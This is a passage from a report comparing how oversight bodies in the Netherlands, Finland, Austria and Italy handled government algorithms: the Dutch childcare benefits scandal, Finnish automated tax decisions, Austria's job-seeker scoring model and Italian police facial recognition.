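The Ombudsman tried again in May 2019, after one of the families won in court. In *Reactie op uw brief over de tegemoetkoming aan vraagouders kinderopvang* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2019), the state secretary referred him to an advisory committee that was looking into the matter. The committee reported in November 2019, 27 months after the Ombudsman had recommended compensation, and the government then decided to compensate the families.

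### The data protection authority's investigation and fines

The data protection authority received its first tip in April 2017, before the Ombudsman had published anything. According to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, a childminding agency in Eindhoven had found out that the tax office kept parents' second nationality in an Excel file. A nursery in Almere reported that half of its parents had lost their benefit, almost all of them of foreign origin.

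The authority asked the tax office about this, and in July 2017 the tax office replied in writing that it had no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. The director of the benefits office did not concede until April 2019 that this reply was incorrect or incomplete. A few months before the Dutch reply, Australia's Ombudsman had also put written questions to a ministry and received a misleading answer.

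In February 2018 the Ombudsman opened a second inquiry, into the benefits office's risk profiles, and the tax office sent him documents. The data protection authority requested the same documents and saw that second nationalities were still in the system. The Ombudsman dropped his inquiry that December, but it had given the authority the evidence it needed.

The authority's inspectors visited the benefits office on 25 April 2019. They questioned the director and staff, demanded documents and examined the database themselves, where they found a person listed as both Dutch and Turkish. Six weeks later the office formally stopped requesting nationality in its fraud searches. That summer it began to erase the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, and it finished in June 2020. Two years earlier, the system had held records of 1.4 million people with more than one nationality. The timing suggests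 that the inspection, more than any later penalty, prompted these changes.

The model had already stopped using its nationality indicator in October 2018, so the authority cannot take credit for that change. According to the tax office, retraining had shown that the indicator no longer helped to predict errors. The authority also could not establish how long searches of applications by nationality had continued. An employee had ordered a monthly overview in 2013 and later deleted the searches, citing the GDPR.

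Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* reports that Aleid Wolfsen, the authority's chairman, said the tax office had misled his investigators several times. This may explain part of the delay, but the authority already had the power to inspect in 2017 and took two years to use it.

In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, dated 25 November 2021, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million for keeping the second nationalities and for using nationality in the risk model and the fraud searches. The minister had admitted all three violations. The authority set aside its usual limit of €1 million per breach because the case was so serious, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing*. All three practices had ended at least 16 months before the fines, and the cabinet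 had resigned ten months before them.

In April 2022 the authority fined the tax office another €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The Associated Press's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reported that the list included 270,000 people. The largest part of the fine, €1 million, was for having no legal basis for the list, according to *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'* (2022), a summary on the European Data Protection Board's website. Another €450,000 was for waiting more than a year before asking the tax office's own privacy officer for advice on the risks. These fines documented the violations but did not protect the people affected.

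### The human rights institute's statistics

Parents who suspected discrimination had difficulty proving it because the tax office did not explain in its letters why it had chosen to check them, and the administrative courts looked mainly at the written reasons for a decision. Parents could complain to the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch human rights institute, but its opinions are not binding. By February 2021 it had received 35 complaints, and the government had promised it €300,000 a year for two years to handle them, according to NL Times' *35 discrimination reports filed against Tax Authority* (2021).

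The institute decided to test the whole system before judging individual cases. According to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, it asked the tax office for data on everyone who had received childcare benefit in 2014 and 2018. It then compared people of foreign origin with people of Dutch origin and published the results in 2022 in *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*.

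| How much more often people of foreign origin were affected | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by the risk model | 8.39 times | 5.74 times |
| Selection because the benefit was high | 5.60 times | 3.52 times |
| Investigation by the anti-fraud team | 16.10 times | Team disbanded |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 times | 5.08 times |

The figures do not show how much of the gap came from the nationality indicator, since other indicators may also have singled out families of foreign origin, or whether those families made more mistakes in their applications. But under equal treatment law, a large gap creates a presumption of discrimination, so the tax office now had to prove in each individual case that it had not discriminated.

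The institute also went further than the data protection authority. In 2020 the authority found discrimination by nationality but not enough evidence of discrimination by race or ethnic origin, partly because it had examined how staff used one piece of data. The institute measured who was affected, which is the better test for a self-learning model because removing a forbidden indicator does not guarantee a fair outcome.

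The institute's work came very late for most of the victims. By February 2022, almost 20,000 people had received initial compensation and about 32,000 more had applied, according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2022).

### What lawyers, journalists and members of parliament achieved

Lawyers won the first concrete change in court. In March 2017 the Council of State, which is both the highest administrative court and an adviser on legislation, ruled in one family's case that the benefits office had ignored the rules for suspending payments. The office stopped ending benefits in this way and promised to reassess the 2014 cases it had rejected. The Ombudsman reported these concessions five months later but had not caused them.

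Courts were a slow remedy, however, because for years they upheld the all-or-nothing approach. The Council of State changed course only in October 2019. DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reported that Wolfsen later accused the Council of discrimination over its earlier rulings against parents.

Journalists at RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw made the use of nationality a public issue. In May 2020 the tax office admitted that it had singled out people with dual nationality for extra checks, and that 11,000 people had faced stricter screening as a result, according to DutchNews.nl (2020). The data protection authority published its report two months later.

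Pieter Omtzigt, a member of parliament for the Christian Democrats, had been asking about the case since 2017. His questions that summer led the state secretary to send parliament the tax office's reply to the Ombudsman (Snel, 2017). In a later debate, with some of the parents in the public gallery, Omtzigt said that the tips behind the 2014 action dated from 2011 and that the problems had been resolved by 2013, according to the records of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house.

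In June 2020 the lower house voted for an inquiry into what ministers had known. The committee heard witnesses under oath and reported on 17 December. It blamed the government, the legislature and the administrative courts, and found that ministers had repeatedly given parliament information that was incomplete, wrong or late. The cabinet resigned the following month.

Only parliament could remove the ministers, and it needed its own inquiry to be sure of the facts. The inquiry committee built on the work of the oversight bodies. Its account begins with the Ombudsman's report, and it did not investigate the nationality question because the data protection authority had already dealt with it. The Ombudsman's advice failed in 2017, but his report gave members of parliament and lawyers an official finding to quote for the next three years. If the government had replied more frankly in 2017,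 the inquiry would probably have been unnecessary.

### What the Dutch built afterwards

The scandal made the government more willing to admit fault. In May 2022 it acknowledged for the first time that institutional racism had played a part in the tax office's treatment of ethnic minorities, according to DutchNews.nl (2022). The admission followed an investigation by the accounting firm PwC, which found that the tax office had treated donations to mosques as a sign of possible fraud.

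It also led to more checking of software. The Netherlands Court of Audit's 2022 audit examined nine algorithms used by nine public bodies and found that only three met basic requirements. Like Ontario's auditor general four years later, the Dutch auditors had access to the systems themselves. They also acted without waiting for a complaint, whereas the Ombudsman had acted only after a lawyer's letter and the data protection authority only after a tip. But the audit was not binding, and the police and the migration service resisted its criticism.

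The data protection authority now also coordinates the supervision of algorithms across the Dutch government and economy. It reports regularly on the risks of algorithms and AI, including the overseers' own lack of capacity and expertise. It cannot rely on the public register to find government systems, because the register was missing nearly all the AI systems that the Court of Audit counted in 2024.

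Advice from the oversight bodies seems to have more influence when the government writes its own policy. In December 2021 the human rights institute published a legal test for risk profiles that use ethnicity or nationality, and the Dutch government based its official position on that test. This is progress compared with 2017, when the finance ministry was considering whether it could afford to apologise. But the government did not need to pass a law to adopt the test, and it could drop it just as easily.

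Warnings about legislation had less effect. The data protection authority and others objected to a bill, known by its Dutch initials WGS, that would let public agencies pool data to detect fraud and crime. Parliament amended the bill and passed it, because the authority can only advise on legislation and cannot block it.

The childcare cases show why the objection was serious. Tips about childminders reached the benefits office from the police, municipal health services and other parts of the tax office. Staff combined them with nationality, income and family data from several databases, and a family could lose its benefit over an unproven suspicion. In 2024 a second parliamentary inquiry concluded that the use of data to fight fraud had violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment (Dutch House of Representatives, 2024). Agencies have good reasons to share data about real fraud,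 as the Bulgarian case showed. But when they pool suspicions, a family needs a quick way to find out who started one and to correct it. The parents of 2014 waited years for that.

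## Finland: ombudsman criticism that led to a law on automated decisions

The Dutch National Ombudsman asked for compensation in 2017, and the government took 27 months to agree. Finland's Parliamentary Ombudsman also cannot cancel a tax bill or make an agency switch off a program. In November 2019 Maija Sakslin, the Deputy-Ombudsman responsible for tax matters, declared the Tax Administration's automated decisions unlawful. Her criticism helped bring about a general law on such decisions, which took effect in May 2023. The software kept running in the meantime, and the government wrote the law to let it continue.

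### How the tax software decided

The Tax Administration's software decides cases automatically, except those that meet conditions staff have programmed to send a case to an official. It issued at least 14.5 million decisions a year, according to the Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022), the bill that became the new law. About five million of these were ordinary income tax assessments, and 4.8 million set the rate of tax withheld from people's pay. Most of the decisions needed only arithmetic on undisputed facts.

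Other agencies also settled matters automatically. Kela, the social insurance institution, settled tens of millions each year, mostly pharmacy reimbursements, and the transport agency settled nearly 13 million.

The taxes that businesses calculate and declare themselves, such as value added tax, carried more risk. If no return arrived, the software sent a reminder. If the business still didn't file, the software estimated the tax and added 25%, so an estimate of €2,000 produced a bill for €2,500. *Lagbundenhetskravet vid automatiserat beslutsfattande i myndighetsverksamhet enligt finsk rätt*, Suksi's study of how Finnish constitutional law applies to automation, cites the Ombudsman's figures of about 300,000 reminders and 112,000 estimated assessments a year. A case could go from the first letter to collection without any official looking at it.

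Sakslin's ruling concerned two cases in which this had gone wrong. In the first, a return was inconsistent about the type of tax, and a series of automatic letters failed to clear this up. The software then issued a decision with a 20% surcharge and a late-payment penalty. The taxpayer had already paid the tax and had to file an objection to get the decision reversed. In the second, the software sent 11,000 farmers and other primary producers letters threatening them with estimated taxes and surcharges for no valid reason. The agency said none of them had to pay anything as a result.

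### Why Sakslin found the decisions unlawful

Her main objection was that no statute allowed software to decide cases. The Finnish constitution requires every use of public power to be based on an act of parliament. The tax laws did mention automation, but Sakslin read those provisions as covering how the agency investigates a case, not how it decides one. Her objection applied even to decisions that were arithmetically correct.

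She also objected that nobody was clearly responsible. Under the constitution, Finnish officials are personally liable for their official acts, both criminally and for damages. When a program issues a surcharge, it is hard to say which official has acted. The Tax Administration had automated on a large scale without properly examining whether it needed legislation to settle such questions.

Her third ground was how the agency treated taxpayers who wanted an explanation. It gave them a general telephone number, answered by people who had taken no part in the decision. In a separate ruling the same year, she found that an automated decision did not show whether the agency had considered the taxpayer's arguments, why it had rejected them, or whom to contact. The Administrative Procedure Act required this information.

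Sakslin wanted parliament to regulate how agencies select cases for automation and how they publish their algorithms in a form that ordinary people can understand. Australia's Ombudsman had avoided the question of legality in his Robodebt report two years earlier, but Sakslin called the Finnish practice unlawful, and the government could not easily stop it.

### The Constitutional Law Committee

Much of the force of Sakslin's ruling came from parliament's Constitutional Law Committee. Finland has no constitutional court, so this committee of elected members judges whether bills comply with the constitution, and parliament follows its interpretation. If the committee requires an amendment, the government must accept it or use the procedure for constitutional exceptions, which requires a two-thirds majority.

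The committee had been examining software since 2016, when the government planned to pay a basic income to 2,000 randomly chosen people. The committee wanted the law to specify how Kela would draw the sample and to address publication of the program code. Parliament then required Kela to publish the code before the experiment began.

In 2018 and 2019 the committee objected to four bills that would have allowed automated decisions, because they did not define precisely enough which matters software could decide. One of them, on immigration, would have made the director general of the immigration service answerable for every automated decision. The committee called this "imaginary and artificial", since it was unclear which acts the director would be answering for when nobody directly controlled the decisions. Parliament passed the immigration law in 2020 without the clause on automation. The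 committee also told the government to stop proposing separate rules for individual agencies until it had studied the need for a general law.

Parliament did not ask the committee for an opinion before passing an earlier bill, from 2018, that let software approve certain forestry subsidies.

In her office's 2022 comments on a related tax bill, Sakslin wrote that her finding had relied on the committee's assessment (Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia, *Lausuntopyyntö luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi eduskunnalle automaattista päätöksentekoa verotus- ja tulliasioissa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi*, 2022). The two warnings were therefore not independent, and the committee probably deserves more of the credit for the law. But the committee reviews bills, and the Tax Administration had automated its decisions without a bill. Sakslin applied the committee's reasoning to a system already in use.

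The Chancellor of Justice, who like the Ombudsman supervises whether public authorities obey the law, did the same for Kela. In April 2021, after an inquiry he had opened himself, Chancellor Tuomas Pöysti concluded that Kela lacked the legal basis that the constitution and the GDPR require for automated decisions. The GDPR bans fully automated decisions with significant effects on a person unless, for example, national law allows them and provides safeguards. Pöysti did not suspect that Kela had failed its customers. Kela admitted the lack of a legal basis and asked for legislation.

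### From the ruling to the statute

The Ministry of Justice published a preliminary study in February 2020, twelve weeks after Sakslin's ruling. Two working groups and several public consultations followed, and the Chancellor of Justice checked the bill before it went to parliament in September 2022. The committee gave its opinion on 20 January 2023 (Hirvonen 2023). Parliament approved the law on 23 February, according to the pension insurer Varma's *Automated decision-making* page, and it took effect on 1 May.

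The government's bill proposed changes to five statutes, with the main rules in two of them. The amendment to the Administrative Procedure Act (*Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen*, Finlands författningssamling, 2023, in Swedish) allows an authority to decide a matter automatically if nothing in it calls for case-by-case judgment, or if an official has already made that judgment. A person has the right to have the decision reviewed free of charge, and software may not decide the objection. This right does not apply when the software simply grants a request that affects nobody else.

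The amendment to the act on information management covers how agencies build and supervise automated decision systems. Under the government's bill, an agency must document and test each process, name the people responsible for compliance and quality control, and correct errors without delay. Before using the process, it must adopt and publish a deployment decision that gives the grounds for automating and lists the main documents.

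| What Sakslin criticised | What the 2023 legislation does |
|---|---|
| No statute allowed software to decide | Allows it for matters that need no case-by-case judgment |
| Nobody was clearly responsible | Gives named officials duties, with criminal liability |
| The public could not tell how the system worked | Makes agencies publish deployment decisions |
| Taxpayers' explanations might go unread | Guarantees that a person handles objections |
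| Decisions did not name anyone to contact | Exempts automated decisions from the duty to name a contact |

She lost on the point in the last row. She had criticised the Tax Administration for breaking a rule, and parliament then removed that rule for automated decisions. People now learn that software decided their case and where to find the deployment decision, which is more useful to a journalist or a lawyer than to a taxpayer who wants to talk to someone.

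### Whether the law excludes machine learning

The law requires automated decisions to follow "processing rules", a term that the government's drafters believed excluded machine learning. Sakslin agreed with the aim but thought the wording too weak. In her comments on the draft, the Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia's *Lausuntopyyntö luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022), she pointed out that the draft used the term 86 times and asked for a clear definition. She suggested "predefined, unchanging processing rules", so that a system could not alter its own rules without human approval.

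In the section on automated decisions, Parliament required officials to prepare the rules in advance on the basis of the applicable law, and referred to a definition in the information management statute. The section does not include the word "unchanging", but it may be stricter than her proposal. A model that an agency trains once and then freezes is predefined and unchanging, yet its criteria come from past cases rather than a statute. For example, the Dutch benefits office's risk model had learned that nationality helped to predict errors, which no official had derived from the law on childcare benefits.

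The ministry had taken a similar view from early on. In *Assessment memorandum on the need to regulate automated decision-making within public administration*, Vainio, Tarkka and Jaatinen (2020) wanted to limit automation to results that follow mechanically from the law and unambiguous facts. The transport agency, Traficom, says it does not use learning AI to make automated decisions.

A Finnish agency may not let a machine-learning model decide a case alone, but the law covers only decisions that no person reviews and approves. The patent and registration office, PRH, explains that a decision its system drafts for an official to process does not count as automated decision-making. A model could therefore write a draft that a busy official approves in seconds, and the 2023 safeguards would not apply. This is a serious gap because agencies that want to use machine learning have a reason to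 keep an official in the process who adds very little.

Agencies also decide for themselves, in advance, which kinds of cases need individual consideration. Under the bill, the Information Management Board can inspect deployment decisions and the documents behind them. If it finds serious faults, it can point them out and set a deadline for the agency to report what it has done. The bill does not let the board stop the system, so this remedy is similar to the corrective action plan that Canada's government has proposed.

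### Why the criticism carried weight

The Ombudsman is hard for a government to remove because the constitution of 1919 created the office. The Parliamentary Ombudsman of Finland's *Summary of the Annual Report 2019* (2020) describes how the Constitutional Law Committee added the office to a government proposal that had left it out. In 1932 the government tried to abolish the office, but the committee and parliament refused. The constitution also requires the Ombudsman to report to parliament every year, including on shortcomings in legislation, so pointing out a missing statute is a normal part of the Ombudsman's work.

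Unlike most ombudsmen, Finnish ombudsmen can also have officials prosecuted. The website of the Parliamentary Ombudsman of Finland lists a 2012 case in which Sakslin ordered the prosecution of a debt enforcement officer, who was fined. An official who continues a practice after such an office has called it unlawful therefore risks being personally prosecuted.

It is hard to know how much the threat of prosecution mattered to the Tax Administration, since it was weakest where software made the decisions. Sakslin wrote in 2022 that recent trials of officials had shown that a court may be unable to hold anyone responsible, even when the law was broken, if the rules do not clearly assign the task. The new duties for named officials should make prosecution more realistic. She also warned against making officials put their names to decisions made by a machine, and preferred to hold people responsible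 for designing and checking the system.

The government also had its own reasons to act. Prime Minister Sanna Marin's programme promised more digital services and AI in social security, but the committee's objections had blocked the legislation needed to deliver them. Several agencies had stopped developing new automation because they did not know what the law required. According to estimates in the bill, adapting existing systems would cost €10–12 million, plus about €6 million a year, while replacing them with people would take thousands of additional staff.

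Finland is a weaker test of how well criticism works than it first appears, because its government could satisfy its critics by passing a law that it also needed for its own plans. The Ontario government would have given up some freedom by accepting its commissioners' advice, and the Dutch finance ministry would have had to pay compensation.

### What continued after the ruling

Sakslin could not issue binding orders, as the Austrian and Italian data protection authorities did against similar systems. Suksi noted in 2021 that the Tax Administration and Kela could keep using their old systems while waiting for a general law, though he assumed they had already changed some problematic details. At 14.5 million decisions a year, the Tax Administration would have issued about 50 million between the ruling and May 2023.

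Parliament then gave existing systems another 18 months, until the end of October 2024, to meet the new conditions. Until then, even the ban on deciding objections automatically did not apply to them. Taxpayers waited almost five years after the ruling for the full set of safeguards.

Stopping all the software would have been unreasonable, since most decisions were routine and replacing it would have required a long transition. Continuing to automate the estimated assessments with surcharges is harder to excuse. They were under 1% of the total, and they were the decisions in which a mistake cost people money. The agency could have moved at least some of them to officials while the ministries wrote the law.

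Riikka Koulu and a co-author, Esko, of the University of Helsinki criticised how the law was drafted. According to a university release reproduced in India Education Diary's *Empowering Citizens*, public authorities shaped the law on their own terms and largely left out the views of citizens, who end up checking the quality of automated decisions by complaining about them. The right to a human review does depend on such complaints, because it helps only people who notice a mistake and object.

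There is little public evidence on how well agencies follow the new rules. PRH has published its deployment decisions, and the Tax Administration still decides some matters entirely by software, according to YTJ's *Automated decision-making*, an official page for businesses. The clearest recent finding about the tax agency concerns its messaging service. The European Network of Ombudsmen's *Measures to improve digital services in the Tax Administration* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Sakslin found the agency had not given customers a secure way to send messages, although the law required one and she had expected improvements in an earlier decision.

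## Austria and Italy: orders against job-seeker scoring and police facial recognition

The data protection authorities in Austria and Italy can issue binding orders, whereas Finland's Deputy-Ombudsman could only criticise the tax software. In August 2020 the Austrian authority banned a program that the public employment service had built to score job seekers. In April 2021 the Italian authority, the Garante, gave an unfavourable opinion on a live facial recognition system that the police had bought but not switched on.

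Neither system went into nationwide use, but the Austrian authority spent five years defending its order in court and lost. The Italian government needed a new law before it could go ahead, and that law was still not in force in September 2026.

### How the Austrian model sorted job seekers

The employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), began developing the system in 2016 to spend its training budget more efficiently and give its advisers more time for people with middling job prospects.

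In *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (2018), Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter describe fitting a logistic regression to the service's past cases. This is a formula that adds or subtracts a number for each characteristic of a person and converts the total into a probability. The model predicted a person's short-term chance of getting at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months, and their long-term chance of getting at least 180 days in the next two years. A short-term chance above 66% put a person in the "high" group, and a long-term chance below 25% put them in the "low" group. Everyone else was "medium".

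The published equation gives the short-term chance on the first day of unemployment, so it shows who was rated high but not who was rated low. The total starts at 0.10 for an Austrian man under 30 with only compulsory schooling and a steady work record. A total of *s* becomes a probability of e^s / (1 + e^s), which for 0.10 is 52%. A completed apprenticeship adds 0.28, and one short spell of unemployment in the past four years adds 0.65, perhaps because seasonal workers tend to return to their employers. With both, his total is 1.03.

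The people in this table have the same training, health, work record and region as he does.

| Job seeker | Total | Chance | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man under 30 | 1.03 | 74% | High |
| Man aged 30 to 49 | 1.03 − 0.13 = 0.90 | 71% | High |
| Woman aged 30 to 49 | 0.90 − 0.14 = 0.76 | 68% | High |
| Woman aged 30 to 49 with care duties | 0.76 − 0.15 = 0.61 | 65% | Not high |
| Man aged 50 or over | 1.03 − 0.70 = 0.33 | 58% | Not high |

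A 40-year-old father who looks after his children stays at 71%, because the model counted care duties only for women. Among newly unemployed people with full records, it gave a high rating to 39% of men and 21% of women.

The service planned to give the most support to the medium group, so the mother in the table would probably have got more help than the father. People in the low group kept access to 90–95% of support measures but not to expensive specialist training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. Only 4% of people with full records started in this group, but it included 45% of those still unemployed after a year.

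### What the service told the equality body

Austria's equality body, the Gleichbehandlungsanwaltschaft, sent the employment service (AMS) a list of questions in March 2019. The AMS reply, *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), contains the fullest defence of the model.

The service argued that the deductions for women and older people reflected what had happened to earlier job seekers and were not penalties. It said the model added points for women after long unemployment, because their chances were then better than the comparison group's. It had counted care duties only for women because its analysis found no effect on men's employment. The service said programmes for women and older people would continue, and part of the budget would remain reserved for older people.

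It also claimed at least 80% accuracy for the high group and 85% for the low group. At that accuracy, up to 20 of every 100 people rated high would not find enough work within seven months, although the service planned to give this group the least attention. Its fairest point was that critics should compare the model with the alternative, an adviser's unaided guess.

The reply does not address the awkward part of the equality body's question, which is that a forecast can be accurate because employers discriminate, and a public agency that bases its support on such a forecast has to justify doing so. The later court cases were about data protection, so the judges did not decide whether the deductions were discriminatory.

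The service had also discussed the plans at length with Kräuter, an Austrian ombudsman. He wanted people to be free to accept or refuse a subsidised job when everyone agreed that it would not lead to lasting work. The service answered that the law did not allow this, because an offer was binding if the measure helped, and the service could not pay for a measure that did not help.

At that stage the service could say it had only "analysed and categorised" people and had not yet treated anyone differently because of a score. The pilot had begun at the end of 2018.

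### The ban and the first appeal

The data protection authority opened its own investigation more than a year into the pilot. It sent its questions on 10 March 2020 and got answers on 11 August, according to a ministerial reply published by Parlament Österreich (2021). Five days later it banned the scoring from 1 January 2021, the day advisers nationwide were due to start using it. The ban would not apply if a suitable legal basis existed by then.

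The authority gave two main reasons, which Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), later summarised. The first, similar to the Finnish Deputy-Ombudsman's objection, was that the law on the employment service set out its goals and tasks but did not authorise it to create new information about people by profiling them. The second was the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions with significant effects. Advisers formally made the final decision, but only under internal instructions that nobody outside could enforce, and the authority expected that shorter appointments would lead them to adopt the score routinely.

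The service described the score as a "second opinion" for advisers. In training slides from April 2020, released by the digital rights group epicenter.works, it told staff that advisers make the decisions, with some exceptions. The service's own rules fixed the group for some people, such as young people, and a further check could overrule the adviser (AMS, 2020).

The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban on 18 December 2020, two weeks before it was due to take effect. The judges thought existing law already allowed the service to assess people's prospects from this data, and that doing so by computer made no legal difference. They accepted that advisers made the decisions. They considered whether advisers might copy the score to be a question of how well the service enforced its rules, which was not before the court.

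### Three more years for the next ruling

The authority appealed, and on 21 December 2023 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof rejected its argument that a legal basis was missing. The court held that the strict Austrian rule for official acts did not apply, because job counselling is open to anyone, including people who receive no benefits. It also found that the employment service's statute described the task and listed the data clearly enough.

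The authority did better on automated decisions because of a judgment the EU's Court of Justice had delivered two weeks earlier. That case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use when deciding on loans. The court held that a score is itself an automated decision if the later human decision depends heavily on it. Otherwise, a company could avoid the ban on such decisions by having one party calculate the score and another sign off on the decision.

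The Austrian judges applied this to the job seekers. The score could largely determine a job seeker's group even though an adviser made the final choice. If it did, the system was illegal without a law that permitted it and contained safeguards, and the judges found no such provision in the employment service's statute. But the lower court had not established how much weight the score carried, so they sent the case back to it.

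The same reasoning might close part of the gap in Finland's 2023 law, because an agency whose officials sign whatever a model drafts could still be breaking the GDPR.

The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban again in its second ruling, on 1 September 2025. According to PPC Land, the judges found that advisers had to interview each job seeker and were "authorized or even obliged" to depart from the score when they disagreed with it. The software could not overwrite their corrections. Advisers could see an explanation of each score and ask a specialist in the office to check it. Managers monitored whether advisers were simply accepting the results.

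The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to follow a computer's recommendation. The judges saw no sign that these advisers would do so, given their training and instructions. This part of the ruling is less convincing, because instructions don't show how advisers behave in practice. The best evidence would have been how often advisers changed a score during the pilot, but the service says it deleted all the data in 2020.

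### A legal victory for a deleted system

Johannes Kopf, the head of the employment service, said that the ban covered storing the data as well as using it. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service therefore deleted everything in autumn 2020 and lost almost all of its investment of about €2.5 million. It may have deleted the data sooner than it had to, since the ban was not due to start until January and the court annulled it in December.

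In May 2022 the service still planned to introduce the three groups nationwide, according to Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2022), in *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen*. By the time it won, Kopf thought too much time had passed and that one would probably now use AI instead of a regression.

The ban kept the system from going beyond a voluntary pilot, even though the courts twice annulled the ban. Kopf complained that the public had prejudged a lawful project, and he had a point. A binding order can irreversibly damage a system that later turns out to be legal, and the authority did not bear that loss. But it had acted before the scoring became compulsory, when a mistaken order would cost public money, while a mistake by the service might have deprived thousands of people of training.

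### The Italian police and SARI Real Time

The Italian police bought their facial recognition system, SARI, in 2017. It had two parts, Enterprise and Real-Time, and the police wanted to expand both, according to IrpiMedia's *Lo scontro Viminale-Garante della privacy sul riconoscimento facciale in tempo reale*. The Garante's 2021 opinion concerned Real-Time.

*Italian DPA issues an Unfavourable Opinion on Facial Recognition* describes SARI Real Time, a system that officers could install wherever they needed it. Cameras would film a defined area, and software would compare each passing face with a watchlist of up to 10,000 people and alert the police to a match. The interior ministry presented the system as a tool to help officers maintain public order and safety.

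The system would look for only a limited number of people, but to find them it would have to process the face of everyone who walked past. The Garante objected that this included people at political and social events, even though the police had no interest in them. It called the result "a form of indiscriminate/mass surveillance", as translated in IAPP's *Garante does not favor use of Sari Real Time system* (2021). It also found that no Italian law allowed the police to process biometric data in this way.

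Garante Privacy's statement *Riconoscimento facciale* (2021) set out what such a law would have to contain. The law should define when the police could use the system, without leaving them wide discretion. It should also settle who can be put on the watchlist, what happens after a false match, and whether the system works properly for people from ethnic minorities.

EU law on police data, which is separate from the GDPR, requires the police to consult the data protection authority before starting certain risky kinds of processing. The authority's opinion came before the system was active, which mattered most, but about four years after the purchase. A review after the contract is signed can still protect the public, but by then the money has been spent.

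### Parliament's temporary ban

In December 2021, eight months after the opinion, parliament banned facial recognition cameras in public places until the end of 2023. It later extended the ban to the end of 2025. In February 2026, a law that prolonged many other deadlines extended the ban again, to 31 December 2027, according to Rete Diritti Umani Digitali (2026), a network of digital rights groups that had campaigned for the extension.

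The ban had an exception for judicial investigations and for preventing and prosecuting crime, and EPIC's *Italy Institutes Partial Moratorium on Facial Recognition* (2022) described its scope as unclear. Under the 2021 law, however, police could use the exception only with a favourable opinion from the Garante. This turned a partly advisory opinion into something close to a veto over SARI Real Time. Parliament could give the Garante this power, which is unusual for an oversight body, only because the Garante had already rejected the system.

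The Garante also enforced the ban elsewhere. In November 2022 it took action over the city of Lecce's plans for a facial recognition system. IrpiMedia's *Privacy watchdog halted facial recognition at Rome's Olympic Stadium* reports that the Garante also stopped a system already in use there. The stadium case shows a weakness of any rule that requires operators to ask first, because an operator can start without asking and the authority then has to find out and intervene.

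### Who had to wait

When the Garante refused in 2021, the police had no live system in operation. The ministry needed a new law or a more favourable opinion, and the police went without the cameras for as long as politicians took to agree. The authority did not have to win any dispute to keep it that way.

The Austrian authority's position was much weaker than its order suggested. After a court first annulled the order in December 2020, nothing in the court's decision prevented a nationwide launch, and observers expected one in spring 2021. If the employment service had kept its data, advisers might have scored job seekers for almost three years before the Verwaltungsgerichtshof found fault with the lower court's reasoning, and for nearly two more before the final ruling.

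Stopping a finished system is difficult because the agency has already spent its money and trained its staff, which gives it a strong reason to appeal. If a court suspends or annuls the order, the system can go ahead. British police went further and tried live facial recognition on the public before judges had ruled on it. In Austria, the system could not launch because the data had been deleted, but an authority cannot count on that happening.

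The comparison is imperfect because live surveillance of crowds arouses more opposition than scoring job seekers, and Italy's parliament might have banned the cameras whatever the Garante had said. Austria's model had also not been fully launched when the authority acted, and banning a program that millions of people already depended on would probably have been even harder.

Waiting has disadvantages too. Live facial recognition might have helped the Italian police find dangerous people, and those who missed out on that benefit have no decision to appeal. There was also no final ruling on whether the Garante was right, whereas Austria's litigation produced a detailed answer on how much human involvement the law requires. But if a slow decision has to disadvantage one side, it seems fairer for that to be the ministry, which can draft a bill, than people who don't know that a camera is scanning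 them.

A government that does not want to wait can also ask the legislature to change the law, as happened with the order against Europol.

### The decree of 2026

Italy's government took that route in 2026, using the decree that adapts national law to the EU's AI Act. The Act allows the police to use live facial recognition in public only for a few serious purposes, and only if national law provides for it.

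Ministers gave the decree preliminary approval on 10 June. Two weeks later, the government sent the draft, Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), to the Senate for an opinion. It covered live facial recognition to prevent and investigate crime, as well as searches of recorded images from places and events that raised public order concerns. According to the business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, one revision required police to seek a prosecutor's authorisation within 24 hours of starting a search of these recorded images.

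Matteo Piantedosi, the interior minister, promised that there would be no "Big Brother" and no mass filing of citizens. He said the police could not use databases built by copying faces from the web, which would rule out a service like Clearview's, or decide against anyone on the basis of a match alone. The last promise partly addresses the Garante's 2021 concern about false matches. Padella (2026), in *AI Act all'italiana*, replied that the draft still allowed the police to collect the faces of everyone at a public event, including a political demonstration. The Garante had raised the same objection about SARI, and the minister's assurances do not meet it, because limits on how the police use a match do not protect people whose faces are scanned without producing one.

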